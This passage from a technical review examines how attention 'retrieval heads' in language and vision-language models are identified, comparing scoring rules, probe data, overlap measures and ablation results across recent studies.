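In Llama, the new score added 0.66 points and the reasoning needles added 0.96, which was 59% of the total gain. In Mistral, nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning needles, but the gain was only 0.4 points. As in the QR comparison, the copying score on the new data is missing, so these shares are uncertain.

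It isn't clear that reasoning explains the gain, either. In Llama, the new needles helped most on Qasper, a set of questions about single research papers, where the score rose by 3.3 points. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, it rose by 0.1. In Mistral, the Qasper score fell by 0.8 and the MuSiQue score rose by 0.7. The new needles also include a wrong answer, so their effect could come from this distractor as well as from the reasoning step. Testing needles with only one of these features would help separate their effects. Fu and colleagues also tried eight settings for dividing the cache and reported the best result, which makes gains of a few tenths of a point less reliable.

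The choice of heads matters less when memory is plentiful. With 1,024 tokens per head, replacing both the old score and the old needles added only 0.27 points in Llama and 0.24 in Mistral. A head that receives too small a share of memory at 128 tokens per head may still get enough at 1,024.

### Changing only the calibration text

Two methods from 2026 allow a cleaner test because their developers changed only the calibration data. Both methods shrink the vectors in the cache instead of discarding tokens, so they measure how much detail each head needs rather than whether it needs distant text.

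In *STAR-KV*, Bhatnagar, Moradifirouzabadi and colleagues (2026) learned how many of the 128 dimensions in each head's keys to keep. They calibrated LongChat, a long-context Llama model, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and then on two other general collections, C4 and RedPajama. The number of dimensions kept changed by an average of 1.6 or 1.7 per head, or about 1.3%. Average accuracy on six short tasks was 61.5% with FineWeb-Edu, 61.4% with C4 and 61.2% with RedPajama. Using FineWeb-Edu with a different random seed also gave 61.2%, so changing the dataset affected accuracy no more than changing the seed did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest difference between datasets was 0.7 percentage points.

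This is good evidence that one broad collection of web text can replace another. It provides little evidence about whether passkeys or questions can replace web text, because all three collections are similar mixtures and the accuracy tests don't require long-range retrieval.

In *RACE*, Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026) compressed models using either general web text (FineWeb-Edu) or data from the tasks themselves for calibration. Their method keeps the dimensions in which a head's queries and keys are most active on the calibration text. Calibrating on the same dataset as the test usually gave the best result, up to 5.4% better than FineWeb-Edu. Related datasets sometimes helped too, as when calibrating on science questions from SciQ improved results on the ARC-Challenge science exam. Most differences were under 6%, and the researchers recommend FineWeb-Edu when the final task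 is unknown. They also briefly retrained the compressed models on FineWeb-Edu, which may have reduced the differences between calibration sets.

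## Whether a model has one set of retrieval heads or many

A model may use the same fixed group of heads whenever it retrieves information from its context, as the name "retrieval heads" suggests. If so, any reasonable probe data should identify that group, and two lists of heads found with the same scoring rule on different data should differ only by chance. Alternatively, the model may have a larger pool of heads, with each task relying on some more than others, or the heads that retrieve information may change from one generated token to the next.

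These claims lead to different predictions when a researcher keeps the scoring rule and changes the probe data.

| Claim | Lists found on different tasks | Removing the heads found on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Nearly identical | Harms all retrieval tasks |
| Shared pool | Overlap, and more so for similar tasks | Harms that task most, similar tasks next |
| Token by token | Depend on which tokens the replies contain | Misses heads that only a few tokens need |

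A model could also switch between members of a pool from token to token, so the last two claims can both be true. Suppose five heads copy only digits and five copy only letters. All ten would average 0.5 on answers that are half digits and half letters, and so look like a fixed set, but the digit heads would score zero on answers that are names.

### Head scores on different tasks

Tran and colleagues changed the subject of their probe questions but kept the same task, which was to find the passage that answers the question. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao and colleagues compared head scores across tasks that differ more. They scored heads on the real versions of their three tasks: one-fact questions (MDQA), three-fact questions (MuSiQue) and citing documents (SummHay). They scored heads on the citation task twice, once for copying the right document's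 number into the reply and once for picking out the text that supports the statement.

They compared the scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when no head has a nonzero score in both.

| Scores compared | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact and three-fact questions | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| One-fact questions and document numbers | 0.44 | 0.74 |
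| Three-fact questions and document numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| One-fact questions and supporting text | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Three-fact questions and supporting text | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Document numbers and supporting text | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The two question-answering tasks use much the same heads, and the citation task uses them less, as we would expect if the tasks drew on a shared pool. But Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each task, so some of the differences may come from training. The separate training also makes the value of 0.84 more convincing, because the scores agree despite it.

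The lowest similarity in each model (0.08 in Llama, 0.07 in Mistral) is between the two scores on the citation task, so a change of task can't explain it. To cite a document, the model must recognise the supporting text and then write a number, and different heads seem to do these two jobs. The formulas also differ. The document-number score is the share of answer tokens a head copies, while a head gets full credit on the supporting text for a single token. These low values are evidence that one task can involve several kinds of retrieval, but they don't measure how much heads vary between tasks.

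Which retrieval heads a model uses also seems to depend more on what it has to find than on the form it comes in. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, eight models had to find a number that was either spoken or shown on screen. The two versions shared between 69% and 83% of their top heads, and the rank correlation over all heads was between 0.88 and 0.92. The correlations were lower when the study compared spoken digits with a search for a natural image. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Latent Reasoning and Target-Language Generation via Retrieval-Transition Heads* that languages also often share retrieval heads, but that other heads control the switch into the language of the reply.

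### Removing one task's heads and testing another

Similar scores don't prove that two tasks depend on the same heads. A more direct test is to remove the heads found on one task and measure how much performance drops on the other.

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues used eight tasks, each extracting one type of fact from 10-K filings, the annual reports that companies submit to the US securities regulator. They ranked QR heads separately for each task in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removed the top heads for one task at a time, and measured accuracy on all eight. Within each model, removing one task's heads also lowered accuracy on the other tasks.

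They then checked whether the same task's heads did the most damage in each model. After they accounted for the number of heads removed, the pattern in one model explained only 2 to 15% of the variation in another. The models were more similar in which tasks failed when heads were missing, with one model's pattern explaining 18 to 59% of the variation in another. Some tasks are apparently fragile whichever heads a researcher removes, perhaps because they are harder to begin with. The damage done by a probe task's heads in one model is therefore a poor reason to choose that task for another model.

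Anand and colleagues also restored the original outputs of the QR heads after removing them. This recovered a substantial part, and sometimes nearly all, of the probability that the correct answer had lost, while restoring random heads or other heads in the same layers did not. The QR heads therefore carry information about the answer. But all eight tasks extract facts from one kind of document, so the damage would be expected to spread between tasks whether the model has a fixed set of heads or a shared pool.

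Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used a wider range of tasks, though they studied a copying error instead of successful retrieval. If a prompt says that the capital of Japan is Tokyo and then asks for the capital of China, the model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". Zheng and Shi looked for the 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal best corrects this error. They searched separately for each of 19 relations, such as country and capital or animal and category, and once more on a mixture of all 19.

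Each list of heads was scored by the share of the lost preference for the right answer that it restored, where 1 means all of it. Lists did best on the relation used to find them, scoring 0.51 above the average list tested on that relation. Lists from related relations scored 0.07 above average, and lists from unrelated relations scored 0.05 below. We would expect this order if relations shared a pool of heads, but the drop from the same relation to a related one (0.44) is much larger than the drop from a related relation to an unrelated one (0.12).

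The heads from the mixed search restored 1.46 on average, slightly more than the 1.40 for lists found on the tested relation itself. Values above 1 mean that removing the heads more than made up for the error. About 33 of these 80 heads were also in a typical single-relation list, compared with 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also point out that 75 of the 80 appear in at least one single-relation list, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 63 would appear in at least one of 19 random lists of 80 heads.

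The mixed search is the most useful part of this study for anyone choosing probe data. A search on one relation found some heads that work across relations and others that help mainly with that relation. The mixed search, which used varied probe data, favoured the first kind. Removing the heads found by single-relation searches also impaired ordinary fact completion, where the prompt contains no misleading sentence, more than removing those found by the mixed search.

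### Which heads copy at each token

All these searches average over examples, which hides any changes within a single reply. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied Wu and colleagues' copying test to each token separately, counting a head as active only at the steps where it passed. Their needle was a random identifier of digits and letters, so the model couldn't have seen it in training.

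In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads passed at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads passed at least once. The active heads at consecutive steps had a Jaccard index of only 0.28 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). The index between the active heads and the fixed top 20 was 0.35.

The index of 0.35 is higher than it sounds, because its maximum was about 0.65. Even if all 13 active heads were in the fixed top 20, the other seven heads in that list would lower the index. The index fell to 0.21 for a fixed top 50 and 0.12 for a top 100, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the active heads don't simply rotate within a somewhat larger pool. Their numbers support the opposite conclusion. The top 100 and the active heads together always number at least 100, so an index of 0.1236 means that the two sets share at least $100\times 0.1236\approx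 12.4$ heads on average. Nearly all of the 13 active heads are therefore in the top 100.

The last column of the table makes the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Active heads per step | Heads active at least once | Jaccard index with top 20 | Active heads in the top 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 9.6 |
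| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 18.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 6.1 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 138 heads outside the top 100 copied something, but together they account for less than 5% of all copying. A fixed list of about 100 heads therefore covers most of the copying, but a list of 20 is too short to describe what the model does at each token.

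Within that pool, the active heads change from one token to the next. The scoring rule probably exaggerates this, because each head gets either 1 or 0. If a head puts 0.31 of its attention on the right token and 0.30 on the first word of the text, it counts as active, and a tiny shift at the next token makes it inactive. But the changes are partly predictable. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's final internal vector, and it reached an F1 score of 0.83 in Llama-3.1-8B, while guessing the fixed top 20 at every step would score roughly 0.52.

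They also found that this vector correlates strongly with which heads are active one or two tokens later, which they describe as a sign of internal planning. A simpler explanation is that the vector indicates whether the model is in the middle of copying the identifier, in which case it will probably copy the next token too.

### Is the masking test fair?

Lin and colleagues tested whether a fixed list can replace the heads active at each token by generating every token twice. First, the model produced the token normally, and they noted which heads were copying. Then they discarded the token, masked those heads, and had the model produce it again. For comparison, they masked heads from the fixed list or random heads instead.

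Masking the heads active at each step made Llama-3.1-8B fail at nearly every text length and needle position, while masking fixed heads made it fail at only some. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues masked increasing numbers of the active heads, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20. Once they had masked at least five, about 4.5 to 7 of the fixed top 20 heads became active in response, but this didn't prevent the failure. The researchers conclude that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable.

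The comparison is unequal, however, because they chose one set of heads using the same token they then tested, so those heads were known to be attending to the right answer at that step. They chose the fixed heads in advance, and some of these would have been inactive at that step, so masking them could have little effect. We would expect a large gap even if all the heads came from one stable pool.

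The two conditions also masked the same number of heads only on average. The number of active heads had a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of nearly 8, so at some steps the researchers masked more than 20 active heads but only about 13 fixed ones. This difference matters more because a single wrong character in the identifier counts as a complete failure, so one badly damaged token is enough to fail the task.

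A fairer test would choose heads in one run and mask them in another run with a different identifier, matching the number of heads masked at each step. Masking the whole top 100 would also help, with 100 random heads as a control. If masking heads chosen at the same point of a different reply did as much damage as masking heads chosen during the current reply, the important heads would depend on the kind of token, and researchers could list them in advance.

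### Questions that need several facts

Lin and colleagues repeated the masking test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Because the answer often isn't copied from the supporting text, they scored each head by the share of its attention that falls on the supporting facts, excluding the first and most recent tokens. Masking the highest-scoring heads at each step again did far more damage than masking fixed or random heads. This score doesn't depend on which token the model writes, so the test is less circular, but the researchers still chose the heads at the step they were testing.

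Another of their experiments on HotpotQA avoids most of this problem. The model first drafts its answer without seeing the passages. When it seems unsure about a sentence in the draft, five heads select parts of the passages by their attention, and the model rewrites the sentence with only those parts visible. The researchers used either five fixed heads or five heads that the small network predicted for that moment. The table gives the F1 of the answers.

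| Model | Heads predicted at each step | Fixed heads | Fixed random heads | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.376 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.305 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.358 | 0.343 | 0.280 | 0.296 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.384 | 0.379 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.111 | 0.233 |

Choosing heads at each step clearly beat using a fixed list in one model, by 0.049. Its advantage was only 0.005 to 0.018 in three others, and it did worse in Llama-3.2-3B. With ten heads instead of five, its advantage in Llama-3.1-8B shrank to 0.011, and fixed heads did no better than random ones. So the large gap in the masking test mostly disappears when researchers have to predict the heads. For finding passages, a short fixed list is nearly as good as choosing heads at each step in most of these models.

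### Changes at the start of the reply

Go and Park (2026) found in *PeekKV* that much of the change happens at particular points. They scored each head by its highest attention to any one position in the prompt, again leaving out the first and most recent tokens, and ranked the heads over the whole reply. They then tested how well a single token could predict that ranking.

The last token of the prompt gave an average rank correlation of 0.58, while the first token of the reply gave 0.77. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the first token of the reply gave only 0.41. Replies to these problems usually begin with about five tokens of formatting, such as the marks that open a block of code. Using the first token with real content instead raised the correlation to 0.77. Go and Park conclude that the active heads change when the model starts to reply and on formatting tokens, but stay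 fairly stable from one content token to the next.

This doesn't directly contradict Lin and colleagues, because a ranking of all heads can stay similar while the top few change rank. The score is also graded and doesn't require copying, so small shifts in attention affect it less.

The change at the start of the reply may also be one reason Zhang and colleagues' QR heads and copy-scored heads overlapped so little. The QR score measures attention before the reply, while the copying score measures it during the reply.

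The timing also mattered when Go and Park used their scores to decide how much of the KV cache each head should keep. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, Llama-3.1-8B got 89.3% when they scored the heads on the first content token and 78.7% when they scored them on the prompt, with the same method of choosing tokens. Yet on ten of the twelve kinds of task tested, a fixed ranking made in advance on other data with Fu and colleagues' method predicted the heads active in the reply better than a method that reads attention from each new prompt.

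### The same question for in-context learning

Researchers have asked similar questions about the heads that let a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separates two parts of this ability. If the examples are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model has to recognise that the answer is one of those two words and learn which word fits which kind of review.

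One study scored attention heads for task recognition and task learning on seven datasets. A task-recognition head writes mostly in the directions of the possible labels, whichever label is right. A task-learning head writes more in the direction of the right label than in those of the others. In Llama-3-8B, removing the 3% of heads that scored highest for task recognition cut the share of replies that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. When the top 3% for task learning were removed instead, most replies were still valid labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

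The task-recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the task-learning heads varied much more. Both comparisons used the same datasets and models, so how much the identified heads depend on the probe data also depends on which function the researcher scores. Some of the variation may be noise, because the task-learning score is a ratio, and a head that writes very little towards any label can still score highly if its small contribution favours the correct one. Comparing two samples of prompts from the same dataset would show how much of the variation is noise.

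Prompts for the same task can also differ in style. A researcher can write a sentence asking for the opposite of a word, or give a few pairs of opposites and leave the last one unfinished. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse". For 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for both styles. They looked only at prompts that the model answered correctly, and counted a head if it described the task in as few as 10% of them. Earlier research they cite found that function-vector heads, which also encode the task, mostly differ between the two styles.

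Similar tasks shared many of these heads, and unrelated tasks often had different ones. But a head on two tasks' lists can contribute something different to each. One head in layer 16 writes words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. The researchers also copied the heads' signals into prompts that gave only a country's name. Signals from either style of prompt about capitals helped the model name the capital, but the same heads' signals from a prompt about currencies did not.

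## When two lists of heads count as the same

In Llama-3.1-8B, two styles of prompt shared 73% of heads, while QR and copy-scored lists shared 8 of 32. To judge whether these overlaps are high or low, we need to know how many heads two lists would share by chance, and how many they would share if the only change were new examples of the same kind. The answer also depends on how long the lists are and how we measure agreement.

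### Five measures that can disagree

Researchers compare the results of two searches in several ways:

- The shared count is the number of heads on both lists.
- The Jaccard index can look low even when two lists have much in common. Two lists of 64 that share 32 heads score 32/96, or 0.33.
- Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) compares the order of all the heads in the model and needs no cut-off.
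- Cosine similarity compares the scores themselves, so the highest-scoring heads have the most influence.
- Agreement under ablation asks whether removing either list harms the model in the same way.

In this invented example, two searches score the same six heads.

| Head | Score in search 1 | Score in search 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| R | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| S | 0.02 | 0.00 |
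| T | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| U | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A researcher who keeps the top two heads gets P and Q from one search and P and R from the other. The lists share one of three distinct heads, so their Jaccard index is 0.33. They differ because Q and R are almost tied and swapped places. The rank correlation is 0.71, and most of the shortfall from 1 comes from S and U, which hardly respond in either search. The cosine similarity is above 0.99 because it mostly reflects P. If the model depends only on P, removing the heads on either list does the same damage.

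Most heads in a real model resemble S, T and U, so rank correlation is hard to interpret. Bayram found that 86% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly zero on one measure of retrieval, and therefore didn't rely on rank correlation for that model.

### Chance and sampling noise in Llama-3.1-8B

If two lists of $k_1$ and $k_2$ heads come at random from a model with $H$ heads, each head on the first list has a $k_2/H$ chance of being on the second, so the lists share $k_1k_2/H$ heads on average. Two random lists of 32 heads from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, would share $32\times 32/1024=1$ head on average.

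Zhang and colleagues counted the heads that appear in both the QR and copy-scored lists. They also repeated the QR search on three separate samples of 128 questions from Natural Questions. Tran and colleagues compared their CoRe heads with both the QR and copy-scored heads.

| Lists compared in Llama-3.1-8B | Length of each | Shared | Jaccard index | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR and copy-scored | 32 | 8 | 0.14 | 1 |
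| QR and copy-scored | 64 | 32 | 0.33 | 4 |
| QR, different samples of one dataset | 64 | 51 to 53 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 4 |
| CoRe and copy-scored | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| CoRe and copy-scored | 32 | 16 | 0.33 | 1 |
| CoRe and copy-scored | 64 | 30 | 0.31 | 4 |
| CoRe and QR | 8 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| CoRe and QR | 32 | 27 | 0.73 | 1 |
| CoRe and QR | 64 | 53 | 0.71 | 4 |

The QR and copy-scored lists share 8 heads. Fewer than one in 100,000 pairs of random lists would share at least that many, so the two searches clearly find related heads, though Zhang and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the two kinds of head have distinct roles. This comparison slightly underestimates the overlap expected by chance, because retrieval heads tend to be in certain layers. If both lists came from the same half of the model, chance alone would give 2 shared heads instead of 1.

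The samples from one dataset provide a better standard for high overlap. About 12 of the 64 heads differ between them even though the score and the type of question stay the same, so a change of data should count as important only if it changes the list by more than that. QR and copy-scored heads still differ by this standard. They share 28 more heads than chance would give, which is 58% of the roughly 48 we could realistically expect from two searches for the same thing, based on the overlap between two QR samples. This comparison, like the masking experiment, changed both the score and the data.

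The noise level depends on the model and the sample size. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lists from the three QR samples had between 50 and 57 of 64 heads in common. In both models, the heads in the three lists ranked passages almost equally well.

### The length of the list can change the verdict

In Llama, the top 8 CoRe heads and the top 8 copy-scored heads have none in common. Two random lists of 8 would usually share none either, so we can't tell from these lists whether the two scores are related. When the lists are extended to 32, half the heads are the same.

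The CoRe and QR scores mostly pick out the same heads for a large pool but differ on which heads rank highest. Their top 64 share 53 heads, the same number as QR lists from two different samples. Their top 8 share only 3, while CoRe lists from two separate samples share an average of 7.3. There may also be a small real difference between the scores' top 64, because Tran and colleagues used 1,000 questions for both scores, which should leave less sampling noise than Zhang and colleagues' 128.

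The number of top heads to compare depends on how researchers will use the list. In Tran and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, Llama ranked passages best with 4 CoRe heads and Mistral-7B with 9, so agreement on the first few heads matters most for ranking. For an ablation study that removes 32 or 64 heads, agreement on a longer list matters.

Even lists with the same name can differ between studies. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, the top 32 CoRe heads include 27 of their QR heads and 16 of their copy-scored heads, so at least $27+16-32=11$ of those 32 must be on both the QR and copy-scored lists. Zhang and colleagues found 8 heads shared by the QR and copy-scored lists in the same model. One possible reason for the difference is that the two studies used different questions to identify QR heads.

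### Why the last places on a list are unstable

A head near the cut-off can drop off the list after a tiny change in its score. Tran and colleagues prove a bound on how often this can happen. Suppose each example gives a head a score between 0 and 1, and let $\Delta$ be the true gap between the lowest-scoring head that belongs on the list and the highest-scoring one that doesn't. With $N$ independent examples and $H$ heads, the probability of finding exactly the right list is at least

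$$1-2H\,e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$$

Two heads can wrongly swap sides of the cut-off only if at least one of their averages is off by $\Delta/2$ or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average is far from its true value, the probability of an error this large is at most $2e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$ for each head. Summing these probabilities over all $H$ heads gives the bound.

To be 95% sure of the right list in a model with 1,024 heads, we set the second term to 0.05 and solve for $N$:

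$$N=\frac{2\ln(2\times 1024/0.05)}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{21.2}{\Delta^2}$$

The formula requires about 2,100 examples to guarantee the right list when the gap is 0.1. Tran and colleagues report gaps of only 0.0004 to 0.006 between the 8th and 9th heads. A gap of 0.006 would require about 590,000 examples, and a gap of 0.0004 more than 130 million. Tran and colleagues used 1,000 examples, which is enough to guarantee the right list only if the gap is at least 0.15.

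The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a search with fewer examples can still find the right list. Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as possible from one example to the next, and real scores may vary much less. Tran and colleagues measured how stable the list is in Llama by comparing the top 8 heads from independent samples.

| Examples in each sample | Heads shared, of 8 |
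|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 6.8 |
| 400 | 7.1 |
| 600 | 7.3 |
| 800 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 |

Using 100 examples identifies most of the same heads as using more, but the last head on the list still changes when the number rises from 600 to 1,000. The scores of the dropped head and its replacement have a correlation of 0.80 across questions, so Tran and colleagues consider the two heads nearly equivalent. This is plausible and fits the stable rankings, although easy questions may raise the scores of many heads together. The correlations between other pairs of high-scoring heads would show whether 0.80 is unusual.

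Tran and colleagues also say that clear gaps in the scores help explain why CoRe lists are stable. That may be true of the top few heads, but not of the cut-off, where the scores are nearly tied. The list is stable there only in the sense that the heads that could take the last place behave alike.

### Comparing changes in data with the noise

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, used one scoring rule to measure how much sampling noise and several changes of data altered the list of heads. They studied vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and adapted the QR score so that the evidence could be a passage or a picture. They kept the top 5% of heads, so two unrelated lists would share about 5% of their heads.

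| What differs between the two searches | Heads shared, text evidence | Heads shared, image evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of examples | 92 to 95% | 85 to 97% |
| Surrounding material: all text, or 40% images | 87% | 72% |
| Length: 8,000 or 128,000 tokens | 71% | 60% |

The noise figures come from Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B, while the other rows are averages over three and six models, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, changing the length clearly has a larger effect than changing the sample. For image evidence, changing the surrounding material also has a larger effect than changing the sample, even though the question and the evidence stay the same.

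The lowest overlap between samples was 85%, for image evidence in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each sample had only 20 questions, and each question was tested with the evidence at six positions. About 9 of the 58 selected heads differed between samples, although the rank correlation over all heads was 0.986. Of the heads selected in only one search, 94.4% still ranked in the top 7% in the other. The highest average score for image evidence in this model is only about 0.10, compared with 0.42 for text, so the scores of heads near the cut-off are probably closer together.

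Lists of heads found at short and long context lengths look much more alike when compared by ablation than by the number of heads they share. Li and colleagues removed heads found at 8,000 tokens and tested the model at 100,000 tokens or more. Accuracy fell to zero for image evidence and to 9.1% for text. Removing heads found at 128,000 tokens brought both to zero at short lengths. Each list therefore includes heads the model needs at the other length, but the heads on both lists could account for all of the lost accuracy. Removing only the heads unique to each list would show whether those matter too.

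### Different detectors, cut-offs and conclusions

Bayram's study of rotary position embeddings shows that the scoring rule can change a list of heads considerably without changing the conclusion. These embeddings let a model track word order by rotating parts of each head's query and key vectors, some quickly and others slowly, as the position in the text increases. Bayram asked which of these parts retrieval heads depend on.

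One detector checks how often a head's highest attention falls on the needle when the answer begins. The other feeds the model the correct answer and measures attention from each answer token to the needle. Their lists have low overlap (0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B), but the retrieval heads on either list have smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen and larger ones in OLMo.

Bayram then set the slowest-rotating parts of the selected heads to zero and measured how often the model still found the needle. In Qwen, accuracy fell by 92.5 percentage points with the first detector's heads and by 100 with the second's, although the lists used here had a Jaccard index of 0.14. In Mistral-7B, the index was 0.36, but accuracy fell by only 20.5 points with the first detector's heads, compared with 100 with the second's. Making the same change to other heads in the same layers as the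 first detector's heads also reduced Mistral's accuracy, to 58.5%, but the equivalent test for the second detector didn't reduce it.

Both detectors therefore support the claim that retrieval depends on the slowly rotating parts, but they give different estimates of how strongly. A researcher using only the first detector on Mistral could conclude that the effect is weak and not specific to retrieval heads. So Bayram makes a claim about the direction of the effect across models, but not its size.

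The result about query weights held for detection thresholds from 0.05 to 0.3, but the share of the detected heads that Bayram altered did matter. In Mistral, zeroing the slow parts in the top 31% of these heads lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, which looks like no effect. Altering 62% lowered it by 22.5 points, and altering all of them lowered it by 69. Two researchers with the same ranking could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one kept a shorter list. Numerical precision also changes a list slightly. When Bayram stored OLMo's weights in 16 bits instead of 8, 86 of 91 heads stayed the same.

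### Are text-reading heads different from retrieval heads?

Two studies of vision-language models reach apparently opposite conclusions about the heads that perform optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of text in images. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, conclude that these heads are clearly distinct from retrieval heads. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, find strong overlap between the two sets and conclude that OCR reuses the model's ability to copy.

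Both studies identify retrieval heads by their copying score on ordinary text, and OCR heads by whether a head's highest attention falls on the right part of an image. Baek and colleagues turned needle tests into images and asked the model for the hidden fact, while Huangfu and colleagues had the model transcribe whole images of text, tables and formulas.

Much of the disagreement between Baek and colleagues and Huangfu and colleagues comes from how they measured overlap. Baek and colleagues used the Jaccard index of all heads above a threshold. Huangfu and colleagues emphasise how many of the top 20 heads were the same (13 to 17) and what share of OCR heads were also retrieval heads (74 to 94%). For Qwen2-VL-2B, their figures imply 13 OCR heads for plain text and 31 retrieval heads, with 12 in common. The shared heads make up 92% of the OCR heads but only 39% of the retrieval heads, and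 the Jaccard index is $12/(13+31-12)\approx 0.38$. The table shows the same calculation for their other results.

| Study and model | Images used to find OCR heads | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | Needle tests | 0.35 |
| Baek and colleagues, InternVL2-8B | Needle tests | 0.13 |
| Huangfu and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-2B | Text | 0.38 |
| | Tables | 0.47 |
| | Formulas | 0.19 |
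| Huangfu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B | Text | 0.54 |
| | Tables | 0.65 |
| | Formulas | 0.45 |

The two studies' results for Qwen2-VL are similar on the same measure. Baek and colleagues report 0.35 and consider it low, but it falls within the range of 0.19 to 0.47 from the study that reports strong overlap. When one list has 13 heads and the other has 31, the index can't exceed 13/31, or 0.42, so a score of 0.38 is close to the maximum.

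Baek and colleagues found the opposite imbalance, with an average of 91% more OCR heads than retrieval heads. If that average holds for Qwen2-VL-7B, the index can't exceed 0.52, and a value of 0.35 means about 75% of the retrieval heads are also OCR heads. For InternVL2-8B, the same assumption gives about 34%.

The scoring rules probably explain why the imbalance runs in opposite directions. Baek and colleagues count a head if it attends to any part of the answer in the image, so a head that attends to the "1" while the model writes the "4" of "1234" still counts. Huangfu and colleagues count a head only if it attends to the part showing the token being written, which is closer to the copying score's rule for text. The first, looser rule identifies more OCR heads, including some that find the answer without reading it character by character.

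Huangfu and colleagues found higher overlap than Baek and colleagues in most cases, the opposite of what we would expect from the probe data alone. Baek and colleagues used the same kind of needle test for both searches, once as text and once as images, while Huangfu and colleagues compared two less similar tasks, a needle test and the transcription of whole images. The kind of material still matters, since formulas gave the lowest Jaccard index in both models Huangfu and colleagues tested.

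### Removing the text-reading heads

The ablation results are harder to reconcile. Baek and colleagues removed 20 heads of each kind and tested the models on questions about scanned documents (DocVQA) and ordinary text (Natural Questions).

| Model and test | No heads removed | OCR heads removed | Retrieval heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, documents | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
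| Qwen2-VL-7B, text | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, documents | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, text | 58.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |

In Qwen2-VL-7B, the retrieval heads matter for documents too, but the OCR heads hardly matter for text. In InternVL2-8B, removing retrieval heads does no more harm on documents than removing random heads. This fits the model's low Jaccard index, so some of the disagreement between the studies may reflect a real difference between model families. The retrieval heads didn't matter for Natural Questions in InternVL2 either, though removing them lowered its HotpotQA score from 35.8 to 25.7.

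In Qwen2-VL-2B, Huangfu and colleagues found that removing either set of heads substantially impaired the other set's task. Removing the top 20 retrieval heads raised the error in transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is the worst. Removing 20 OCR heads reduced the share of the needle's words that the model recovered from 91% to between 25% and 40%, depending on which images they used to find the heads. But 20 heads are 6% of the heads in this model and less than 3% of those in Qwen2-VL-7B, so the interventions in the two studies aren't equally severe.

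In Qwen3-VL-2B, the top 20 OCR heads and top 20 retrieval heads share 13 to 15 heads, yet removing the OCR heads didn't affect the needle test. Removing 27 OCR heads lowered recall to 34% when the heads were found with formulas and 41% when they were found with tables, but recall stayed at 97% when they were found with plain text. A large overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that removing one list of heads will make the model fail the other task, perhaps because the remaining retrieval heads are enough.

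Li and colleagues used one scoring rule for text and images and compared lists of equal length, which removes two of the differences between these comparisons. When they turned a text needle into an image, 79% of the top heads stayed the same on average, compared with 51% when they replaced the text task with a search for a picture. The 79% is lower than the overlap they would expect from noise alone in text, so reading from an image changes the list somewhat.

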